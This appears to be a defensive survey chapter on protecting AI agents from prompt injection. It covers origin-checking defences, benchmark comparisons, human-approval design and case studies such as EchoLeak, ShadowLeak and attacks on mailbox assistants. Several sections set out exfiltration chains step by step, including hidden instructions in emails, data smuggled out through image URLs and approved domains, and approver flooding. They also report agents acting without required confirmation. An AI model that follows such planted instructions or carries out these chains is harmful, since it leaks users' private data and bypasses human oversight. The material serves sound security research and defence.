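FIDES protects the planner by hiding text from it. ROPE (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) instead lets the agent read everything and checks where the values in its tool calls came from.

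1. Before any tasks run, the operator lists the tools that change something or send data out, along with the parameters that could do harm, such as an email's recipient. Each of these sensitive parameters gets a default rule about where its value may come from. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted this list for the tests, and the researchers reviewed it.
2. When a task begins, a model called the router reads the user's request, trusted account facts such as the contact list, and the table of rules. It can change a rule to suit the task. It never reads a tool's output, so an injection can't reach it.
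3. As the agent works, ordinary code records the origin of each text, using evidence such as the sender's identity as verified by the mail system. It ignores whatever the text claims about its own origin.
4. Before a sensitive call runs, ordinary code checks each value against its rule.

These are the main rules:

| Rule | Accepted values |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | Values in the user's request or account identity |
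| Sourced | Values in the request, or in verified content from a source the user named |
| Record | Values in the request or in the user's own records, such as past orders |
| Pinned | Only the value or values that the router set from the request |
| Explicit | None, unless the router pins a target that the request names (for irreversible actions such as deleting a code repository) |
| Free | Any value |

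For the office assistant, the router would allow email only to the supplier's address in the manager's contacts. The stranger could still persuade the agent to write a send_mail call with the contract in it, but the router would reject the address.

The rules can change with each request. If the manager asks the assistant to send a report to whichever address Priya gives in her email, the router lists Priya as a source, which makes the address in her message acceptable. An email that only claims to be from Priya would not count.

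### A benchmark where plans go wrong

AgentDojo makes a fixed plan look more effective than it would be in many offices. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. An agent told to pay a particular bill, for example, can plan in advance to read the file and then send the money. A defence can therefore score well by blocking every action outside the original plan.

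AgentDyn was built to remove this shortcut. All of its tasks require replanning, and they average 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 on AgentDojo. A defence that ignores every outside instruction also fails, because each task requires following at least one, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

Ma and colleagues compared ROPE with eleven other defences on AgentDyn. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

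| Defence | Method | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 46.7% | 35.7% | 49.6% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 50.0% | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Spotlighting | Puts markers around outside text | 36.7% | 35.4% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard2 | Classifier | 45.0% | 19.4% | 33.7% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | 1.7% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
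| PIGuard | Classifier | 16.7% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| MELON | Reruns steps with the user's task hidden | 11.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools that seem unnecessary at the start | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program and tracks data through it | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | A model writes and updates rules for each tool | 6.7% | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| DRIFT | Compares actions with an expected plan, and a model judges departures | 18.3% | 19.3% | 3.2% |
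| PFI | Hides untrusted data from the planner | 15.0% | 14.6% | 3.4% |
| ROPE | Checks the origin of sensitive values | 36.7% | 29.4% | 0.3% |

Most of the defences that stopped attacks also kept agents from completing most of their tasks. CaMeL is the extreme case, with no successful attacks and no completed tasks. Its program is fixed before the agent learns what the task requires. *AutoDojo* (2026) adds that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks, so the setup may also have contributed to its failure to complete any.

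Hiding data from an agent can backfire. In one task, the user asked the agent to email Alice Miller the login keys linked to a GitHub account and said her address was in the inbox. DRIFT blocked the agent from reading the keys. PFI hid the address, so the agent made one up and sent the keys there. With ROPE, the router had pinned Alice's address, and the agent found the same address in the inbox and emailed her the keys.

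Across four agent models, ROPE kept the attack success rate on AgentDyn between 0.2% and 0.3%. The number of ordinary tasks agents completed with ROPE varied more, from 84% of the undefended total with GPT-4o to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adaptive attacker barely changed the attack success rate against ROPE, but raised the rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% with Qwen3-235B.

ROPE's advantage was smaller on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. Attacks against it succeeded 3.7% to 4.6% of the time, depending on the model. With GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, ROPE completed about 59% of tasks without an attack. Progent and DRIFT also combined good utility with few successful attacks on these tasks, because the requests usually contained enough detail to plan from.

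This comparison warrants caution because three of ROPE's five authors also helped create AgentDyn, and they did not test FIDES. The results also depend on a strong router. When Ma and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with cheaper models, completion without an attack fell from 36.7% to between 20.0% and 23.3%, and attack success rose to as much as 5.8%. Forbidding the router to loosen any default rule reduced attack success to zero, but completion fell to between 15.0% and 18.3%, no better than DRIFT's.

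For open-ended tasks, Li and colleagues instead favoured training the model itself. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed 53.4% of AgentDyn's tasks under attack, more than any of the structural defences they tested. But 9.0% of AgentDyn's attacks succeeded against it, compared with 1.9% of AgentDojo's. They also acknowledge that AgentDyn's attacks are fairly weak by current standards.

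### What the proofs cover

ROPE comes with a proof about parameters whose rule is prompt, sourced or record. Let A(m) be the origins that a rule m accepts, and C(a) the texts the agent has received so far from origin a. The values the rule allows are:

Allowed(m) = { v : v appears whole in a text from C(a), for some a in A(m) }

"Whole" means that the match can't be part of a longer name. A trusted text that mentions notevil.com does not make evil.com acceptable.

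The proof assumes that the platform correctly identifies where each text came from, that the user's records contain only values from trusted origins, and that the operator's list includes every tool and parameter that could do harm. Under these assumptions, any value the code accepts appears in the user's request or identity, in content from a source the user named, or in the user's own records, so the code never accepts a value that exists only in text an attacker could write.

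An agent could undermine the assumption about records by saving an attacker's value and reading it back later as the user's own data. Ma and colleagues rule this out by requiring that any value the agent saves either come from the platform itself or pass a rule at least as strict as every rule that will later rely on it. If the records are clean before a permitted action, they will stay clean after it and after each permitted action that follows.

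Rewording an attack can change which calls the agent attempts, but it doesn't change the decision about a given value. The router never receives the attack's text, and that text is never added to the trusted texts, so the code makes the same comparison every time. This result is much stronger than a low score on a set of test attacks, but it only concerns where a value appears, not whether the value is correct or whether the user wanted the action.

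FIDES instead guarantees that, if the labels are right, private data can't flow directly into a place where an unauthorised person can read it. The agent's sequence of actions can still reveal something about that data. For example, if an agent sends a reply only when a secret document contains a certain name, anyone who sees the reply and knows this rule learns that the name is there.

### False facts and permitted sources

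Ma and colleagues traced all 51 standard attacks that got past ROPE on the two benchmarks. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's message to its own user, such as a recommendation for a hotel that injected text had promoted. The harm involved no tool call, so there was nothing to check. The same gap lets a supplier's hidden text change the payment terms in the manager's summary. FIDES doesn't close it either, since a model has to read the email to summarise it.

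In another 21 cases, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. For example, a user asked the agent to send a summary of an article to a colleague, Alice, and text in the article got the agent to send her a phishing link as well. ROPE's rules allowed the recipient because the user had chosen Alice. They do not restrict the body of a message, which usually has to be free text.

The last 7 attacks succeeded because the user had let content that an attacker could write supply a sensitive value. The correct value and the attacker's value had the same origin, so checking the origin could not tell them apart.

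Permitted sources can also be wrong. If an attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox and the manager asks the assistant to pay the account given in the supplier's email, ROPE would accept the attacker's account number because it comes from a source the manager named.

Refusing such values can also block legitimate actions. In one test without an attack, a user asked the agent to collect an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which ROPE treated as text anyone might have written, so it refused the payment. Of 411 runs without an attack, 215 failed, and ROPE had refused a call in 96 of those. In 83 of the 96, the legitimate value came only from content that an attacker could have written.

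Better evidence from the platform could reduce both kinds of error. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses the structure of tool results instead of a router. An email's sender arrives in a separate field from the body, so the system accepts addresses from such fields and refuses those that appear only in free text. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE let some attacks through in three of seven groups of tasks, at rates of 1.0% to 4.8%. SPILLWAY let none through and completed more tasks under attack than ROPE in every group. Some of SPILLWAY's filtering rules were written for the wording of this standard attack, which may have helped it complete tasks.

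SPILLWAY's proof assumes that attackers can write only free text. Anyone who sends an email also fills in its sender field, so the proof doesn't cover a stranger who asks for the contract to be sent to their own address. Lim and colleagues tested this situation and SPILLWAY blocked the attack, but only one attack in that test had worked on the undefended agent.

### When everything becomes untrusted

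Labels can restrict a system more and more as it works, a problem researchers call label creep. Each result inherits the restrictions of its inputs, and nothing removes them. After reading a few emails, a long-running assistant may hold almost no data that it can use to choose an action or send to anyone.

Engineers can often show that an input to a conventional program has no effect on a particular output. This is harder with a language model because, as *GIF* (2026) points out, any token in a prompt may weakly affect any later token. A strict system therefore has to assume that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read, even when the real influence is negligible.

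Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents to see how far better organisation could limit the spread of sensitivity labels. An agent that received sensitive data stayed labelled as sensitive for the rest of the task. Dividing the work among more agents and keeping the sensitive tools with a few of them both reduced the spread. Direct links between agents also helped, because data no longer passed through agents that didn't need it, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Even an ideal layout did not prevent the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

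One approach is to estimate which inputs actually influenced an output. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels on an agent using the Qwen3-8B model, with a miss rate of 3.9%. Almost all the tool calls that carried out attacks kept their labels. The estimate makes the system more useful but weakens the guarantee, because an attacker can look for influences the method misses.

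*APPA* (2026) avoids the estimate by having a temporary copy of the agent read the outside text. The copy starts with all the information the original has and takes on the text's labels as it reads. It can return only an answer in a fixed form, and the original continues with its own labels unchanged. Agents using this method completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 test runs with the protection on. As with FIDES, the fixed form limits what an attacker can pass back, but the answer can still be false.

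Sometimes an agent has good reason to follow instructions in an outside document or to release part of a private one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests having a person authorise these exceptions, and cites work on planning that reduces how often the agent has to ask. For example, a manager could approve sharing one figure from a restricted file with a supplier without releasing the rest.

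## Asking a person to approve

A checkpoint can refer a tool call to a person when its rules don't settle whether to allow it. The software holds the call and runs it only if the user approves. The office assistant's policy returns ASK for an email with an attachment or a long body, and its operator could extend this to emails to unknown recipients. With that setting, the stranger's email would lead the software to ask the purchasing manager for approval, and the contract's safety would depend on the manager's answer.

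### Which actions should need approval

Asking a person to approve every action would make the assistant useless, so designers sort actions by risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The risk depends on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it could do. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system for people and agents to work together, in which the model applies nearly the same test. It must ask for approval if an action is irreversible, potentially harmful or impactful, and also whenever it is unsure.

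The office assistant doesn't need approval to read mail or search the contract folder, because neither changes anything. It does need approval to send a document outside the company, because nobody can take the document back. Editing the supplier's bank details also needs approval. The edit itself is easy to reverse, but the next payment may go out before anyone notices the change.

### What the person has to see

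*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if a hijacked agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. A "reply yes to continue" in the agent's own chat offers little protection, because the agent writes the question and anyone with access to the chat can answer it. European rules for online payments offer a better model, because the approval code works only for the amount and payee that the customer saw.

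In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the hijacked agent added a hidden copy to another address. The agent's description of the email didn't mention the copy. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the email when shown this description, but refused it when shown a card that trusted software had generated from the tool call, with both recipients in the title. Across the experiment, the models caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's descriptions and 98% when shown the cards. With the cards, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. The experiment had no human approvers, so it doesn't show how often people would notice an attack.

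Here are two ways to ask the manager about the email to the stranger.

| | Poor request | Good request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | "Send the contract update?" | Send an email from your account |
| Recipient | Not shown | The full address, with a note that it isn't in company records and came from an email received today |
| Data | "The latest version" | The complete supplier contract, with a link to open it |
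| Your instruction | Not shown | "Summarise today's mail about the supplier contract and confirm Thursday's meeting" |
| Effect | Not shown | Someone outside the company will have the contract, and you can't undo this |
| Origin of the wording | The model's account of what it is doing | The tool call, the manager's request and company records |

The manager is dealing with that contract today and could easily approve the poor request. For a payment, a good request would also show the exact amount.

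Even a clear request is no help if the call changes after the manager approves it. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that prevents this:

1. The gateway runs on a machine the agent can't reach. It turns the tool call into a standard description and stores it.
2. It draws the approval request from that description. Any explanation from the agent goes in a separate box marked as untrusted.
3. The user's phone signs a digest of the description, a short code that would be different if any detail were different.
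4. The gateway runs the stored call once, and only if the approval hasn't expired.

Many products lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs the agent loop, and could measure it in eight. In four of those, the call could change between approval and execution. In their experiments, the phone added nothing measurable over a trusted confirmation on the user's own computer, though that would change if the agent gained control of the computer.

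### When the harm lies in earlier steps

An exact description of one tool call can still leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

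Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer saw one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
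| The user's instruction and a log of every earlier step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last design quoted the user's instruction at the top and stated, just above the buttons, that the auditor would receive an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. The volunteer had to decide whether sending it would break the instruction.

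Most of the improvement came from showing more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last design reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of these two designs.

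Better presentation can also mislead people. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence.

### Whether agents ask when they should

In many products, the model decides when to stop and ask for approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an early test of this. OpenAI had trained the agent, which could browse websites and use connected accounts, to ask before completing actions such as making a purchase or sending an email. The test measured recall, the share of cases needing confirmation in which the agent asked for it.

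Overall recall was 91.0%. OpenAI considered this an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. Among critical actions, recall was 100% for financial transactions and changes to permissions, such as who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. On sensitive sites such as email and banking, the agent also had a Watch Mode, which paused its work if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

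A year later, recall was still at about this level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports recall for GPT-5.6 Sol of 98% for financial transactions, 99% for high-stakes communication and 93% for general confirmations, compared with 100%, 100% and 94% for GPT-5.2. By then, developers could add their own confirmation rules to OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions. A recall of 98% means that the model went ahead with about one in fifty of the tested transactions without asking. An operator who needs confirmation before every payment should use ordinary code to require it.

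In September 2026, OpenAI also ran its simulated workplace tests with confirmation rules, which specify when the model must get the user's approval. The rules cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra gained less because its rate of unintended outcomes was already low. That rate fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks was practically unchanged, at 4.3% without the rules and 4.5% with them.

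### People who approve without reading

Recall measures whether the agent asks for approval, but asking helps only if the user thinks before answering. The main objection to human approval is that people who see too many requests stop reading them.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code originally asked users before every file change, shell command and network connection. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts and that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

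A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic used the result to support a change to its product. Even so, the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue.

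The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did much better, refusing 45% of harmful requests even with the least informative design. But they judged only twelve requests, half of them harmful. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to what an office worker would face.

In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so a long record of approvals may reflect habit more than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files.

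An attacker can also cause fatigue by making the agent ask for approval again and again. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test seven runtimes for a limit on repeated requests within a run, and found none. Flooding the approver with requests also worked 45% to 60% of the time against their own gateway, in tests where the approver was a simulated person.

### Asking less often

The usual response is to ask people only about the few decisions that need their attention. An agent in a sandbox can work freely and ask only when it needs to go outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cautions that this works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

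It also helps to ask people only what they can judge. Programmers can often read a shell command, but Anthropic doesn't expect this of the office workers who use Claude Cowork, so it relied on a sealed virtual machine to contain the agent's code. Similarly, the purchasing manager probably couldn't tell whether a line of code is safe, but does know whether a stranger should have the contract.

Another model can answer some approval requests in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that allows harmless actions, such as reading files, and also allows edits inside the project folder because programmers can review those later. A classifier judges the rest from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It isn't given the agent's explanations or the outside text, so neither can directly influence its decisions. If the classifier blocks three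 actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. It later blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the 1,053 testers. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

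An agent can also batch its questions by asking the user to approve a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests they give plans more thought. Leaving every question until the end is less helpful. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirmations during a task reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

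A more precise trigger also reduces the number of approval requests. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT can open a web address automatically if an independent index of the public web already contains that exact address, because such an address is unlikely to hold the user's private data. Otherwise, the agent looks for another site or the user sees a warning with the address. OpenAI rejected a strict list of trusted sites partly because people who see frequent false alarms learn to click through warnings.

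The assistant can take some actions without asking if the software makes them reversible. The office assistant could save its emails as drafts, and the company could hold the first payment to any new bank account for a day. A delay helps only if somebody reviews the action before it takes effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that when the assistant does have to ask, the prompt show whether the user could recover from a mistake.

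### Planning to need fewer approvals

Information-flow labels, which record where data came from and who may read it, can show that many actions need no approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that takes the label rules into account when it plans. Prudentia extends FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the planning model.

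Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. Suppose a harmless email lists ten tasks, each needing an action that the rules forbid after the agent has read untrusted text. An ordinary labelled agent would read the email and ask for approval ten times. Prudentia can show the user the email once and, if the user endorses it, relabel the text as trusted and complete all ten tasks. When no important action will follow, Prudentia can read the text without asking.

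Kolluri and colleagues measured autonomy in two ways. Let v(i) be the number of calls in task i that need a person's approval, and let n be the number of tasks.

human load = the sum of v(i) over all completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(i) ≤ k) / n

TCR stands for task completion rate, so TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without any human help. These are the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

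| Agent | Human load | TCR@0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a call breaks the label rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia had a human load of 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. When approvals were unlimited, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

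Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark for browser agents that Evtimov and colleagues released in 2025. It simulates the discussion site Reddit and the software project site GitLab. The user wants the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, but the posts and issue reports contain attackers' instructions. Kolluri and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent at all, even if the attacker didn't achieve the final goal. The ranges below cover four OpenAI models.

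| Site | Agent | Attack success rate | Approvals per task | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitLab | Asks before every consequential action | 14.6% to 29.2% | 2.87 to 3.65 | 62.5% to 72.9% |
| GitLab | Prudentia | 0% | 0 | 72.9% to 85.4% |
| Reddit | Asks before every consequential action | 36.1% to 61.1% | 1.00 to 1.67 | 25.0% to 47.2% |
| Reddit | Prudentia | 0% | 0 | 50.0% to 63.9% |

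Prudentia needed no human approvals on WASP because an agent can comment or upvote without reading the posts that contain the attacks. AgentDojo is a harder test of autonomy because some of its tasks depend on the content of untrusted text.

These results depend on a person reviewing each request and stopping any harmful call, an optimistic assumption given how Anthropic's testers behaved. Endorsement also makes a single mistake more harmful. If the manager endorses an email without noticing hidden text in it, that text can direct every later step that requires trusted instructions. The request should therefore display everything the model will read, including text that an email program would hide.

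Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users release private data with a similar blanket decision, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. If the manager endorsed an email about the contract, the assistant could act on its contents, but the system would still use the label rules to check who may read a document before the assistant sent it.

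## Guardrails for assistants that read email

A mailbox is one of the hardest places to use an agent safely. Anyone who knows the address can put text in the mailbox, and the same account may hold contracts, salary letters and medical records. People also expect an email assistant to send replies. One connected account can therefore supply all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

A malicious email can work even if the user never opens it. Heinzelmann and Port (2025), in *Stealing emails via prompt injections*, tested a Gmail assistant and found that they could hide instructions in a formatted email, which the model read as instructions even when the user had not interacted with that email. An assistant that searches the inbox reads whatever matches the search, so a stranger's message can take effect later, when the user asks about something related.

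Mailboxes also give access to other accounts, because many websites reset forgotten passwords by emailing a link or code. Zenity's *Account Takeover via Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on Anthropic's browser agent in which researchers gained control of a browser where the victim was logged in to Gmail. They could then read incoming mail and use password reset emails to take over the victim's other accounts.

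Some agents start work when an email arrives. GitLab's *GHSA-fq4x-789w-jg5h* (2026), a security advisory, describes a flaw in AgenticMail, a software package that connects agents to email. Any outside message to a certain inbox resumed the operator's Claude Code session with its permission checks off and the sender's text in the prompt. The software didn't check that the sender was the operator, although a similar part of the same program did.

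### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack on it that needed one email and no clicks. They called it EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack. The source was an email from outside the company, the data was anything the employee's Copilot could read, and the sink was an image in Copilot's answer. Each step got past a different safeguard:

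1. The attacker sent an email that read like a normal business request to a colleague. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions didn't detect it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about company information. Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents, so both were in the prompt.
3. Copilot put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed the format that this one used.
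4. The employee's software loaded the image automatically. It could load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. That service passed the data to the attacker's server.

The email also contained an instruction not to mention it in the answer, so the only unusual thing the employee would have seen was a broken image.

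Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so removing a sending tool would not have helped. A ban on automatically loading remote images would have broken the chain at step 4. The attacker could still have put the data in a link and hoped the user would click it, so the software would also have needed to disable links in answers. Keeping outside mail out of any request that searches internal files would have broken the chain at step 2, but Copilot would then have missed relevant outside messages.

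Reddy and Gujral also suggest wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model not to obey it, but a similar method made no difference in the tests by Kashyap and colleagues.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published the attack on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft said it knew of no case where the flaw had been used against them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

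Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from an AI product in commercial use. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar attack on Copilot from February 2024, but it needed the user to click a link. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in that link, using invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

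### Other ways out of the mailbox

The email program Superhuman also allowed requests to an address that could receive stolen data. PromptArmor found that when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious message could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical emails, to an attacker's Google Form. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison (2026) traced the leak to a rule that allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms uses the same domain and can save data contained in the web address being requested. Superhuman quickly fixed the problem.

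Each company's list of approved sites included one that would store or forward data for anyone. Blocking all remote images is safer because nobody has to predict everything an approved site might do with a request.

ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, used the agent's web browsing to extract data. Researchers at the security company Radware sent an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find private data in a connected Gmail account and open a web address containing that data. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data* reports that the whole attack ran on OpenAI's servers, where the victim's firewall couldn't detect it. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

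A company can't block that route from its own network. The provider has to stop the agent from opening arbitrary web addresses while it has access to private mail, or the customer has to disconnect the mailbox.

### The Manus flaw

Manus is a general-purpose agent that runs in the cloud. Fadilpašić (October 2026) reported in *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* that researchers had found a way around Manus's guardrails. *Manus Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI, describes the product's connections, which show where such an attack could get in and what it could reach.

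| | EchoLeak | An email attack on Manus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | An email that Copilot retrieves to answer a question | An email that Manus reads, or one that starts a task automatically |
| Data | The email and files that the employee can open | Gmail, Google Drive and any other connected service |
| Sink | An image that loads automatically | Unrestricted network access, and any connected service that Manus can change |
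| Limit that breaks the chain | No remote images in answers | Network access only to sites the task needs, and connections that can read but not write |

Manus runs each task in a separate virtual machine, which should keep tasks from interfering with each other. But the agent has full control of that machine and an open connection to the internet, so the virtual machine doesn't prevent data from leaking. Blocking images would stop only one of the many ways data can leave. The last row of the table therefore limits both the network and the connected services.

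An earlier demonstration showed that individual actions need a check too. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* reports that planted text could make Manus open part of its machine to the public internet without asking anyone to confirm. Requiring the user's approval before that tool ran would have interrupted the attack.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

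Researchers carried out all of these attacks to expose flaws, so the results show that the routes existed in real products, but not how often criminals use them.

A company setting up an email assistant should expect criminals to try to attack it, even though the best-documented successes come from researchers. The phishing emails that Barracuda found came from real attackers, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target agents through indirect prompt injection.

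### What providers do

Microsoft and Google both filter text and limit what can happen afterwards. For Copilot, Microsoft uses a classifier to look for injected instructions in incoming content, removes outside links from answers, and restricts where images can load from. Reddy and Gujral report that, after EchoLeak, Microsoft began removing from outside content both embedded images and the link format it had missed. It also reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some situations.

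In June 2025, Google described a "layered defense strategy" for Gemini, which works in Gmail and Google's other office products, according to Tenable's *Why Google’s Warning Highlights Critical Risk of AI Context-Injection Attacks*. Dataconomy's *Gmail AI prompt injection attack* (2025) says that two of Google's measures are training Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks and using detection models to find malicious instructions in emails and files. Both measures work on text, and Google's security framework for agents adds limits on action, such as checking web addresses in an answer before the software displays it.

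Bargury, of the security company Zenity, calls defences that rely on training and filters "an imaginary boundary". The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* contrasts them with technical restrictions that make an action impossible, such as blocking image addresses in Copilot. EchoLeak supports the preference for technical restrictions but also shows that they can be bypassed. Microsoft already had rules for links and images, but the attackers found a link format and an approved site that the rules didn't account for.

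Limits on action matter even more for personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which can act through accounts their users connect. A user connects an account once, and the permission can last for many later tasks. Security Arsenal (2026) points out that injection attacks on assistants exploit this existing consent.

Meta's Rule of Two would require human supervision for an agent that can both read and send a user's mail, and OpenAI's advice on Lockdown Mode would class an unrestricted sending tool as high risk. A user who follows either guideline would give a Dot or Muse agent read-only access to the mailbox, or approve each message before it goes out.

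People who run their own agents have to set most of these limits themselves. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) warns that OpenClaw has few built-in security controls. Varonis researchers connected an OpenClaw agent to a Gmail inbox containing fake business emails and secrets, then ran four phishing simulations. The Hacker News' *New attacks trick OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) reports that an ordinary-looking email was enough to deceive it.

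### A configuration for the office assistant

The purchasing manager wants a summary of the day's mail and a reply to the supplier. The assistant can do both with the settings below. Ordinary code in the mail system and the assistant's tools enforces these settings, so the model can't change them even if it follows instructions in an email.

| Setting | What it stops | What it costs the manager | What still gets through |
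| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant writes drafts and can't send | Mail that leaves without a person's involvement | Reading and sending each draft | A harmful draft that the manager sends without reading |
| Drafts can go only to people already in the thread or named by the manager | Messages to an address planted in an email | Naming each new contact | A harmful reply to a permitted person |
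| No remote images, clickable links or open_url | Data leaving in a web address | Missing pictures, and copying links by hand | An address that the manager copies into a browser |
| No changes to forwarding, inbox rules or account settings | Secret copies of future mail | Setting up rules by hand | Rules created by someone with the manager's password |
| Attachments open in a sandbox with no network access | Malicious files reaching the company's systems | Slower reading, and some files that won't work | False statements or instructions in the text |
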